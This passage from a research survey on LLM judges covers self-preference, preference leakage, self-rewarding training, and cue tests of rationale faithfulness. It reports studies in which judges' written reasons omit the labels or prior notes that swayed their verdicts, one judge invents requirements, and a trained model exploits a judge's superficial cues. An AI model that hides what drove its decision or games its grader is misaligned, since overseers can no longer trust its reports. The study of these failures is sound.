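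A model's preference for its own answers is sometimes justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of this preference was for answers that were better. Researchers have since tried several ways to separate bias from quality.

One way is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the team calculated

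bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places. The bias averaged 1.22 places overall, and all eight models favoured themselves. Revealing the authors' names reduced the bias by 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

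This comparison shows that the judges disagree, but not which of them is right. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer contains a correct fact that the other judges miss, or because the model makes the same error in judging as it did in writing. The figure may also be too low, since each model's "outside" judges include another model from the same company. Comparing scores instead of ranks adds another problem, because some judges give every model higher scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to adjust for such differences.

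Another way is to keep the judge fixed and change the author. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two. They replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the same competitor, and calculated

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the other model's worse answer)

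Across 16 models and nine datasets, weak judging in general explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and the rest was specific to the judge's own answers. The table gives percentages for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Three other language models decided which answer to each instruction was worse.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
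| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing. Larger ones chose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those errors was specific to their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that, among 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased. The judges compared answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Comparing the answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

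The other 89.6% can also be harmful. If the judge and another model both misunderstand the tides, the judge will pick answer B whichever of them wrote it. The verdict is then wrong even though the excess is zero.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then compared these students in pairs, with their teachers as the judges.

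Let w(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j is the judge, and let m(i) be the average of student i's win rates under the two teachers. The leakage score for a pair of students is

½ × [ (w(1, 1) − m(1)) / m(1) + (w(2, 2) − m(2)) / m(2) ]

If the two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins, the score is 24%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the scores were 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

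| The model that wrote the data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Is the judge itself | 23.6 |
| Learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Belongs to the same series as the judge | 8.9 |
| Belongs to the same family but a different series | 2.8 |

The judges were bad at recognising their students' writing, with accuracies between 30% and 53% on a yes-or-no question. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of the teacher. Much of the bias seems to depend on these traces. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

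How the student learns also matters. When teachers chose between two of a student's own answers and the student learned from those choices by DPO, the score was only 5.2%. This is compatible with the growth that Roe and colleagues found with DPO, since their models trained for many rounds and imitated a trait already present in the preferred text. A single round may pass on little bias and still add to the bias from earlier rounds.

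Human labels can show whether the favoured answers deserved to win. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT's output. GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model's answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it did the competitor's. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the gap to 15.6 points, and adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

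### Why a related test set hides shared errors

The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't prove that either is fair. The formula measures how far two judges disagree about their students, so two judges with the same bias would also score zero. Similarly, a test set labelled by a model related to the judge could miss a bias that the two share.

Let e₁ be the judge's error rate, e₂ the labeller's error rate and e₁₂ the share of pairs on which both are wrong. When there are only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same pair always agree, so

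measured accuracy = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Suppose the judge and the labeller are each wrong on 15% of pairs, so the judge's real accuracy is 85%. If their errors never coincide, the judge appears to be 70% accurate when scored against the labeller's labels. This rises to 74.5% if the errors are independent, and to 100% if both are wrong on exactly the same pairs.

Such a test can give a judge a lower score after it improves. If the developer corrects all the judge's errors in the last case, its measured accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. To find the shared errors, the developer needs labels from people, a program that can check the answers, or at least a model that makes different mistakes.

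### Self-rewarding models

In a self-rewarding system, one model writes the answers, judges them and trains on the results. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues built an influential early version from Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on human-written answers and on examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and gave each answer three scores out of five. It then trained by DPO to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. Each round started from the model produced by the previous one.

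| | After human data | After one self-rewarding round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became slightly better at judging, although the new data contained answers but no judgements. Its answers also more than doubled in length. GPT-4 decided which answers won and may have had the same bias toward long answers, although the team's own blind comparisons also favoured the later models. Yuan and colleagues considered the results preliminary and said the improvement would probably level off.

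*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the preferred and rejected answers grow more alike from round to round, which progressively weakens the training signal for DPO. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but for a version in which an answer's reward is the probability that the model already gives it, which is closer to sharpening than to written judgement.

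*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a system that also trains the judge on its own judgements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers, judged each one 11 times, and then acted as a "meta-judge" that compared pairs of those judgements. The team used DPO to train the judge to prefer the winning judgements. To stop answers from growing longer, they chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one.

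The meta-judge quickly became more biased. The table compares its choices before and after one round of training, in per cent.

| The meta-judge picked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement with the higher score | 63.0 | 97.7 |
| The judgement shown first | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| The judgement shown first, when both gave the same score | 47.8 | 87.8 |

The judge learned to be generous because the meta-judge preferred generous judgements. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five after two rounds. To counter position bias, the team had shown each pair of judgements in both orders and given less weight to wins from the favoured position, but the bias still grew and held back further training.

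Ordinary measures of quality showed little sign of a problem. Over the full four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, and its agreement with GPT-4 on pairs of answers rose from 51.5% to 57.4%.

### Measuring growth in a self-trained judge

The meta-rewarding results show that a grading bias can grow when a model trains on its own judgements. But they come from one model and cover only one round of change, so they can't show whether the bias would have kept growing. Without a comparison with restarts, they also can't show whether continuing from the latest model caused the growth.

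A fuller test would start with a fixed set of answer pairs whose correct verdicts come from people or a program. The longer answer would be correct in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. Length bias would be the difference in accuracy between the two halves. Every version of the judge would grade the same pairs. The test would cover at least five or six rounds of training and several random seeds, because single runs proved so unreliable in the experiments by Roe and colleagues.

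The test would also need two comparison groups. In one, training would restart from the initial judge each round. In the other, the judge would train for the same number of rounds on human or constructed verdicts. This second group would show how much of the change comes from the judge's own labels and how much from extra training.

No published study appears to have done all of this, but Roe and colleagues mention two earlier results that come close. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that a length bias grew under repeated DPO, and Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models came to favour their own writing more strongly. Both results make it more plausible that a bias would grow in a self-trained judge, but how much restarting would limit that growth is unknown.

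## Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A biased judge would do less harm if its rationales revealed the bias. A developer who reads "A is better because it is newer" can throw out the verdict, but may not notice the bias if the judge prefers A for being newer and writes "A is better because it is more detailed." Researchers check for this with cue tests, in which they keep the question and both answers fixed, change something irrelevant to quality, and observe whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions what they changed.

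### How a cue test works

Suppose the prompt containing the tides pair also states that answer A dates from 2025 and answer B from 1950. A researcher runs the judge, swaps the two dates and runs it again. The physics of tides hasn't changed since 1950, so the correct verdict is A both times. If the judge picks the answer with the later date each time, the dates must have changed its verdict, because nothing else in the prompt differed. If both rationales discuss only clarity and detail, they leave out the deciding factor.

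The verdict shift rate measures how often swapping the labels changes the verdict. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, calculated both for GPT-4o on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and its rival to 1950, but in only 42 pairs with the dates reversed. Its verdict shift rate was therefore

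72% − 42% = 30%

None of the judge's 200 rationales mentioned a date, so its cue acknowledgement rate was 0%. The other judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never mentioned a label either.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the subtraction used to calculate it gives the net movement towards one label. If 33 of 100 verdicts flipped towards the newer answer and three towards the older one, the rate would be 30%, although 36% of verdicts had changed. A rate near zero can therefore mean either that the label had no effect or that it had opposite effects on different pairs.

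The cue acknowledgement rate has a different weakness, which is that it covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that didn't change. For example, if 114 of 200 rationales mention the date, the rate is 57%. If the verdict shifts on 32 of the 100 pairs, those pairs account for 64 rationales, and all 64 could be among the 86 that don't mention the date. A rate of zero is easier to interpret, because then no rationale for a shifted verdict mentions the date.

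### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. A line after each pair gave one of six kinds of information about the answers:

- the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown)
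- the date (1950 or 2025)
- the author's age (old or young)
- the author's gender (male or female)
- the author's ethnicity (Black or white)
- the author's education (educated or uneducated)

The team had invented all of it. Each judge saw every pair with the labels in both orders, picked an answer and gave a brief reason.

The table shows the results for stories, in per cent. The shifts are towards the story with the later date, the human author or the educated author.

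| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or model: shift | Human or model: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

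In the most extreme case, swapping the dates shifted 71% of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories, but its rationales never mentioned a date. Anyone auditing those rationales would have concluded that the verdicts were based on the writing.

On factual questions, 57% of Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned the date, yet 32% of its verdicts still shifted. For Gemma, the figures were 46% and 37%. Mentioning the date evidently didn't stop it from affecting the verdict, though it gave a reader some chance of noticing the effect.

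Claude 3 Haiku shifted 29% of its story verdicts towards older authors, but again none of the six judges mentioned age in any story rationale. Gender had little effect, with net shifts of at most six points in either direction, and no judge mentioned it.

Ethnicity produced the reverse mismatch. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46% of its rationales on factual questions and Gemma in 25%, but their net shifts were 3% and zero. Either the label had no influence, or it pushed different verdicts in opposite directions. Mentioning a cue in a rationale therefore doesn't prove that the cue influenced the verdict.

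On stories, labels shifted 23% of verdicts on average, and judges mentioned them in 2% of rationales. On factual questions, the figures were 18% and 10%. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on hidden shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. Alternatively, judges may have left the labels out more often on stories because "the author is educated" sounds like an acceptable reason to trust an explanation but an odd reason to prefer a story.

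### How much a silent rationale proves

The required output put the chosen answer before the reason, so these rationales could not have driven the verdicts. The experiment shows that explanations written after a verdict leave out something that influenced it. It doesn't test judges that write their reasons first, as the standard prompt for pairwise judging requires.

The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged omissions. It asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", so a judge could truthfully reply that A gets the physics right without mentioning that a date had changed its choice. Asking what had influenced the choice might have led judges to mention such factors more often.

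With 100 pairs per comparison, only the large effects are reliable. If 30 verdicts flip, all in the same direction, the shift is 30%, plus or minus about nine points. If eight flip one way and two the other, the net shift is 6%, plus or minus about six points, which could be chance. The zero counts are more precise, because when none of 200 rationales mentions a label, the true rate is probably below 3%.

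Some of the labels are at least slightly relevant. An expert is more likely than an unknown author to explain tides correctly, so a judge that can't check the physics might reasonably give some weight to the author's expertise. If it does, a faithful rationale should include that expertise as a reason.

A judge's rationale can leave out a cue that influenced the verdict and still give reasons that are true and important. Suppose a judge's preference is the difference in quality plus a bonus of 2 for the answer labelled "expert". In the tides pair, A's quality is higher by 1, so the judge prefers A by 3 when A has the label and B by 1 when B has it. Without any label, A would still win. So when the judge picks A "because B explains the wrong bulge", that reason was sufficient by itself. A rationale for B that doesn't mention the label is misleading, because B wins only when it has the label.

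Swapping the labels can't show which of the two verdicts changed, but a comparison without labels could. The Blind, Truth, Flip and Placebo probes in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) are designed for finer distinctions of this kind. No cue test measures spurious correctness, which is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reasons in a reference judgement.

#### Current judges

The six judges are now old, and newer ones resist some of these cues. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five current models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Because a judge may change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, the team subtracted those changes:

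excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

If a cue changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 4%, the excess is 8 points. The team called a judge biased only if the excess was clearly above 5 points. By this standard, none of the five judges was biased by the order of the answers, by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a label attributing the worse answer to a famous model.

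Other cues still changed verdicts, including an emotional rewrite of an answer and an invented citation added to the better one. Padding the better answer also turned all five judges against it. These results are harder to call bias, because padding and emotional rewriting can make an answer less clear, and a judge may be right to penalize an implausible citation.

The study also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer and write no explanation. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the five ordinary judges. When the prompt claimed that a majority preferred the worse answer, the ordinary Qwen judge changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, while the two decision models changed 26% and 27%. Writing reasons first may have helped the ordinary judge resist the claim. But the decision models were also trained differently and received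 the question in a different form, and Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate these causes.

The probabilities support the idea that the verdicts a cue flips are often close calls. In most of the tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that the decision models had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts.

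### Deference to a prior verdict

A label about the author only hints at quality, whereas a note from an earlier reviewer can state the verdict outright. Judges often see such notes, for example when a cheaper model screens the answers first. Researchers call the bias toward the earlier verdict anchoring or confirmation bias, but "deference to a prior verdict" is clearer because it avoids confusion with confirmation bias in training.

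Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested this in November 2026, in *Grounded but Not Immune*, on agent judges, which can run code, query databases and open files to check another agent's work. Each judge assessed about 980 tasks with known outcomes. It judged every task three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its original verdict. The majority in each set of three counted as its verdict.

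In the mild version, the note's writer claimed to have only skimmed the work but thought the agent might not have finished. This note flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, or 8% with all tasks pooled. A confident note attributed to a domain expert flipped 31% on average, or 26% pooled.

Some of the 11% may be due to chance. If a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time on a task, the majority of three new verdicts will be wrong about 10% of the time even without a note. The judge is probably more consistent than that on most tasks. Chance can't explain why the confident note flipped nearly three times as many verdicts as the mild one.

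The table shows the effect of the confident note.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note (%) | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 287 | 150 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 78 | 81 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 169 | 126 | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 196 | 120 | 62.8 |

Opus 4.7 went from the most accurate judge to the least accurate when the note was added. Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy did not fall, because the note corrected about as many verdicts as it spoiled, so deference is sometimes useful. In a separate test, telling Sonnet not to defer to any stated verdict reduced the share of its correct verdicts that flipped, from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the share of its wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

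#### Open and silent deference

Brown and colleagues had other models compare the judge's work with and without the note, to find out why correct verdicts had flipped. In 67% to 75% of the cases involving the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it.

Some of these judges explained the reversal. One confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, then marked the task as failed anyway and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." That rationale appears faithful, although the verdict is wrong.

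Others changed how they weighed the evidence. In one case, an agent's research report named a Wikipedia page and cited it in a footnote, but didn't link to it. Without the note, the judge accepted the footnote as sufficient and passed the report in all three runs. With the note, it failed the report in all three, and the rationale in the paper cites the missing link. A reader who checked that reason would find it accurate, even though the missing link had counted for little without the note.

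Less often, the judge invented support for the note. In one case, the task required three distinct text-editing macros, and the agent supplied them. The judge marked the work down because two weren't "meaningful", a requirement the task didn't include.

The 67% to 75% includes both open deference and silent reweighing, so it doesn't show how often the judges disclosed the note's influence. But it shows that a more capable judge can write a rationale full of correct observations and still reach its verdict for another reason.

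Label-conditioned rationales depend on the same tendency, since the teacher is supposed to follow the verdict in its prompt. If the label is wrong, the footnote case suggests that the training example may contain accurate observations weighed to favour the wrong answer. A filter for false statements would not remove such an example.

#### Earlier scores

In August 2026, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested a less explicit form of prior verdict in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The team drew that score at random from values below 4, the mark needed for acceptance.

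Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The drop can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the other details were also added to the prompt.

The effect also appeared in a real classification task with human labels. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages from a compliance system into three classes and got 167 right. When the prompt showed a wrong label as the earlier verdict, GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 17 of those 167 messages, or 10%.

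Asking for reasons first didn't help. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. On the one summary they used for this test, the score it gave fell by 0.63 points with the analysis and 0.43 without it. On the messages, it switched to the wrong label in 20 of 149 cases (13%) with the analysis, which isn't clearly different from the 10% without it. But the required response format put the score before the rationale, so some of the analysis may have come too late to affect the score.

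### Written reasoning outside judging

Studies of question answering offer better evidence on whether reasons that come first are faithful. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) credits two 2023 papers, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, with finding that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact. Turpin and colleagues steered models towards particular answers, and the models produced reasoning that supported those answers without mentioning the steering. The reasoning came before the answer in those tests, so putting reasons first doesn't by itself make them faithful.

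In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. They put hints about the answer into the prompt and found that the models often used a hint but rarely mentioned it. Chua and Evans reported more encouraging results that year. In their tests, reasoning models mentioned an influential cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for ordinary models.

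These rates depend partly on what counts as a mention. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) counts any reference to a professor or to Stanford as acknowledgement when one of its cues is that a Stanford professor favours answer C. A model could write "the professor's view is irrelevant", follow the professor anyway and still be counted as acknowledging the cue.

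Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use a measure that avoids some of these problems. They check only flipped decisions, and they count a detail from the application as cited only if the model discusses it as a factor in the decision. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if it has a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the flipped decisions. Dismissing a factor still counts as citing it, so the sentence about the professor would pass this test too.

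They applied the measure to seven models making decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. For instance, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair, its reasons treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The effects in hiring were similarly small, about three to five points.

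Models' explanations often included the factors they had considered. When the test varied a job applicant's Spanish, six of the seven models cited language ability often enough to fall outside the definition. This may be because speaking Spanish is a respectable reason to hire someone, unlike religion in a loan decision. A judge's rationales could likewise disclose the influences that sound legitimate and omit the rest.

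Omissions can also differ between models. According to *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), when GPT-4o departed from its assigned task, its reasoning most often discussed the structure of the documents without mentioning the departure. Claude's reasoning more often looked responsible but assessed safety instead of doing the task, so a reader would need the original instruction to notice the substitution.

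### Judges before and after training

No published cue test appears to have compared a judge before and after training on pseudo-labels and recorded what its rationales mentioned. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges on a benchmark of controlled changes, such as added citations and claims of majority support, and uses training to reduce the biases they reveal. Because that training aims to remove biases, its results wouldn't show how ordinary pseudo-label training affects them.

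Ordinary training may make omissions more common, because the example judgements usually come from prompts without cues and so give reasons based only on content. A judge that learns to imitate them gets no practice in reporting that a date or an earlier score affected its choice. The image-judging method PARROT even instructs the teacher to hide its use of a reference when it scores single images.

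Training can also push the other way. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran cue tests before and after training models on reasoning that the models had rewritten themselves. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, but the rewritten reasoning is a pseudo-label in the same sense as a judge's. The method has four main steps:

1. A model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a professor's opinion.
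2. A second model reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it. It gets up to ten attempts to make the prediction come out right.
4. The first model trains on the successful versions and learns to avoid the originals.

The measure of success combines two rates, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detects and the share of other answers that it correctly clears:

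score = √(share detected × share cleared)

A second model that correctly identifies every unaffected answer but only a quarter of the affected ones scores √(0.25 × 1), or 50%. A model that labels every answer as affected scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. The improvement extended to kinds of cue absent from training, but not to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one. Hase and Potts tried only to make the models' reasoning show when a cue had influenced an answer, not to stop the models from following cues.

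*JPO* (2026) describes a different before-and-after test, on a model that predicts the outcomes of criminal cases. A teacher model was given each case's outcome and wrote a rationale for use in training. In early experiments, the teacher worked backwards from the outcome, so the team changed its prompt to make it reason forwards from the facts. Legal experts then edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The prediction changed in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases before training, 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 83% after the full method. A model trained on rationales written with the answer in view can therefore become more sensitive to relevant facts. The test doesn't show whether the trained model ignores irrelevant facts, or whether its rationales would mention them if they affected its prediction.

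## Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

Someone tells a chatbot that their presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. Answer A sympathises and offers gentle advice in bullet points. Answer B describes the physiology of stage fright and tells the person to practise more. A judge correctly picks A, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan than a paragraph. In the reference judgement, A is better because it is kind and B is insensitive.

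*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce spurious correctness, a right verdict with the wrong reasons. Training on verdicts alone can't correct it, because the judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whether its reason is "A has bullet points" or "A is kinder". On another pair, a judge that favors bullet points might prefer a cold answer that has them to a kind one that doesn't.

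Cue tests check whether a rationale reports what influenced the verdict, while spurious correctness concerns whether the stated reason is sound.

### Three measures

Suppose a judge compares N pairs and picks the better answer in C of them. In M of those C cases, its rationale also gives the main reasons in a reference judgement. Lai and colleagues define three measures:

label accuracy = C / N

spurious correctness = (C − M) / C

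fidelity score = M / N

The fidelity score therefore equals label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). A judge with 74.1% accuracy and 40.0% spurious correctness has a fidelity score of 0.741 × 0.600, or 44.5%.

To find M, a second language model reads the reference, identifies the factors that decided the verdict, and checks whether the judge's rationale includes them. Vague praise doesn't count. If the reference for the tides pair is that B explains the wrong bulge, the rationale that A is "more detailed" fails, and the rationale that B is about the near side passes.

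### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a model built for judging, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
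| PPE, human choices | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

A developer comparing the two judges' accuracy would have little reason to choose one over the other. The team then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, which earned a reward whenever the judge preferred its answer to another model's. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's average score on outside tests kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

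Lai and colleagues argue that the model learned to exploit the superficial cues that RRM-32B rewarded. That is plausible, since a model trained with a judge that rewards bullet points will learn to write them. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that unsound reasons caused the collapse.

### Rewarding the rationale

R-Align changes the reward so that a judgement earns 1 only if the verdict is right and the rationale matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges this way and two more on verdicts alone, with the same data and settings. The table shows their results on HelpSteer3, in per cent.

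| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Training on verdicts alone made the 14B judge's verdicts slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. Its spurious correctness also rose by about nine points on each of the other two test sets. The 8B judge hardly changed. Verdict-only training evidently doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are sound.

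Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found much the same using human-written reasons. They had GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into short, separate points. Another model then paired the judge's reasons with these points one to one, so one broad remark couldn't count several times. The score is the average share of the human points that the judge recovered.

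| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing, other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The rewards for correct verdicts were nearly identical in the two training runs. *RightDiff* (2026) reports the same pattern. Rewards for verdicts were similar across its training runs, but agreement with reference reasons fell steadily when only verdicts were rewarded.

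The drop on creative writing suggests that verdict-only training does general damage. The benefit of rewarding reasons transferred much less, with a gain of 12 points on HelpSteer3 but only 1.4 on creative writing. The judge may have largely learned to give the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also classified the flaws in individual reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training that rewarded only the verdict raised this share to 62%, while training that also rewarded the reasons lowered it to 0.05%. They suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it, because careful checking has little effect on a reward that depends only on the verdict. But checking seems to help with hard pairs. On JudgeBench, their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0% after verdict-only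 training and 79.1% when the reward included reasons.

The same gap exists in judges of mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict the scores that experts gave to proofs. They note that such a model can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws. They therefore had experts grade the model's criticisms, trained a second model on those grades, and multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the predicted scores were no more accurate than before. The second model also measured this improvement, so part of the gain may come from the first model learning to write criticisms that the second scores highly, rather than better ones.

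### What the next model learns

Lai and colleagues trained other models using their judges' verdicts but not the rationales. A sounder rationale could therefore help only if it came with better verdicts on the new answers these models produced during training.

They trained Qwen3-8B with each of the six judges and tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks. The table reports average scores for groups of benchmarks. Five benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding and exact instruction-following, and have answers that a program can check. The other three cover open-ended conversation, and language models grade the answers.

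| Judge used in training | Five checkable tests | Three conversation tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the R-Align judge produced a model that scored about two points higher overall than the one trained with the verdict-only judge. The trained models improved on the starting model only in the conversation tests, and all of them did somewhat worse on the tests with checkable answers. That drop was smaller with the R-Align judge than with the verdict-only judge, and smaller still with the untrained 8B judge.

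Lai and colleagues also report that the fidelity score predicts these results far better than label accuracy does. Across the test sets, the trained model's average had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the fidelity score and 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy. But the calculation covers only a few judges, including RRM-32B, whose trained model collapsed. Repeating it for HelpSteer3 with just the six judges in the table gives correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but most of the apparent failure of accuracy comes from RRM-32B.

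### References from a model that knew the verdict

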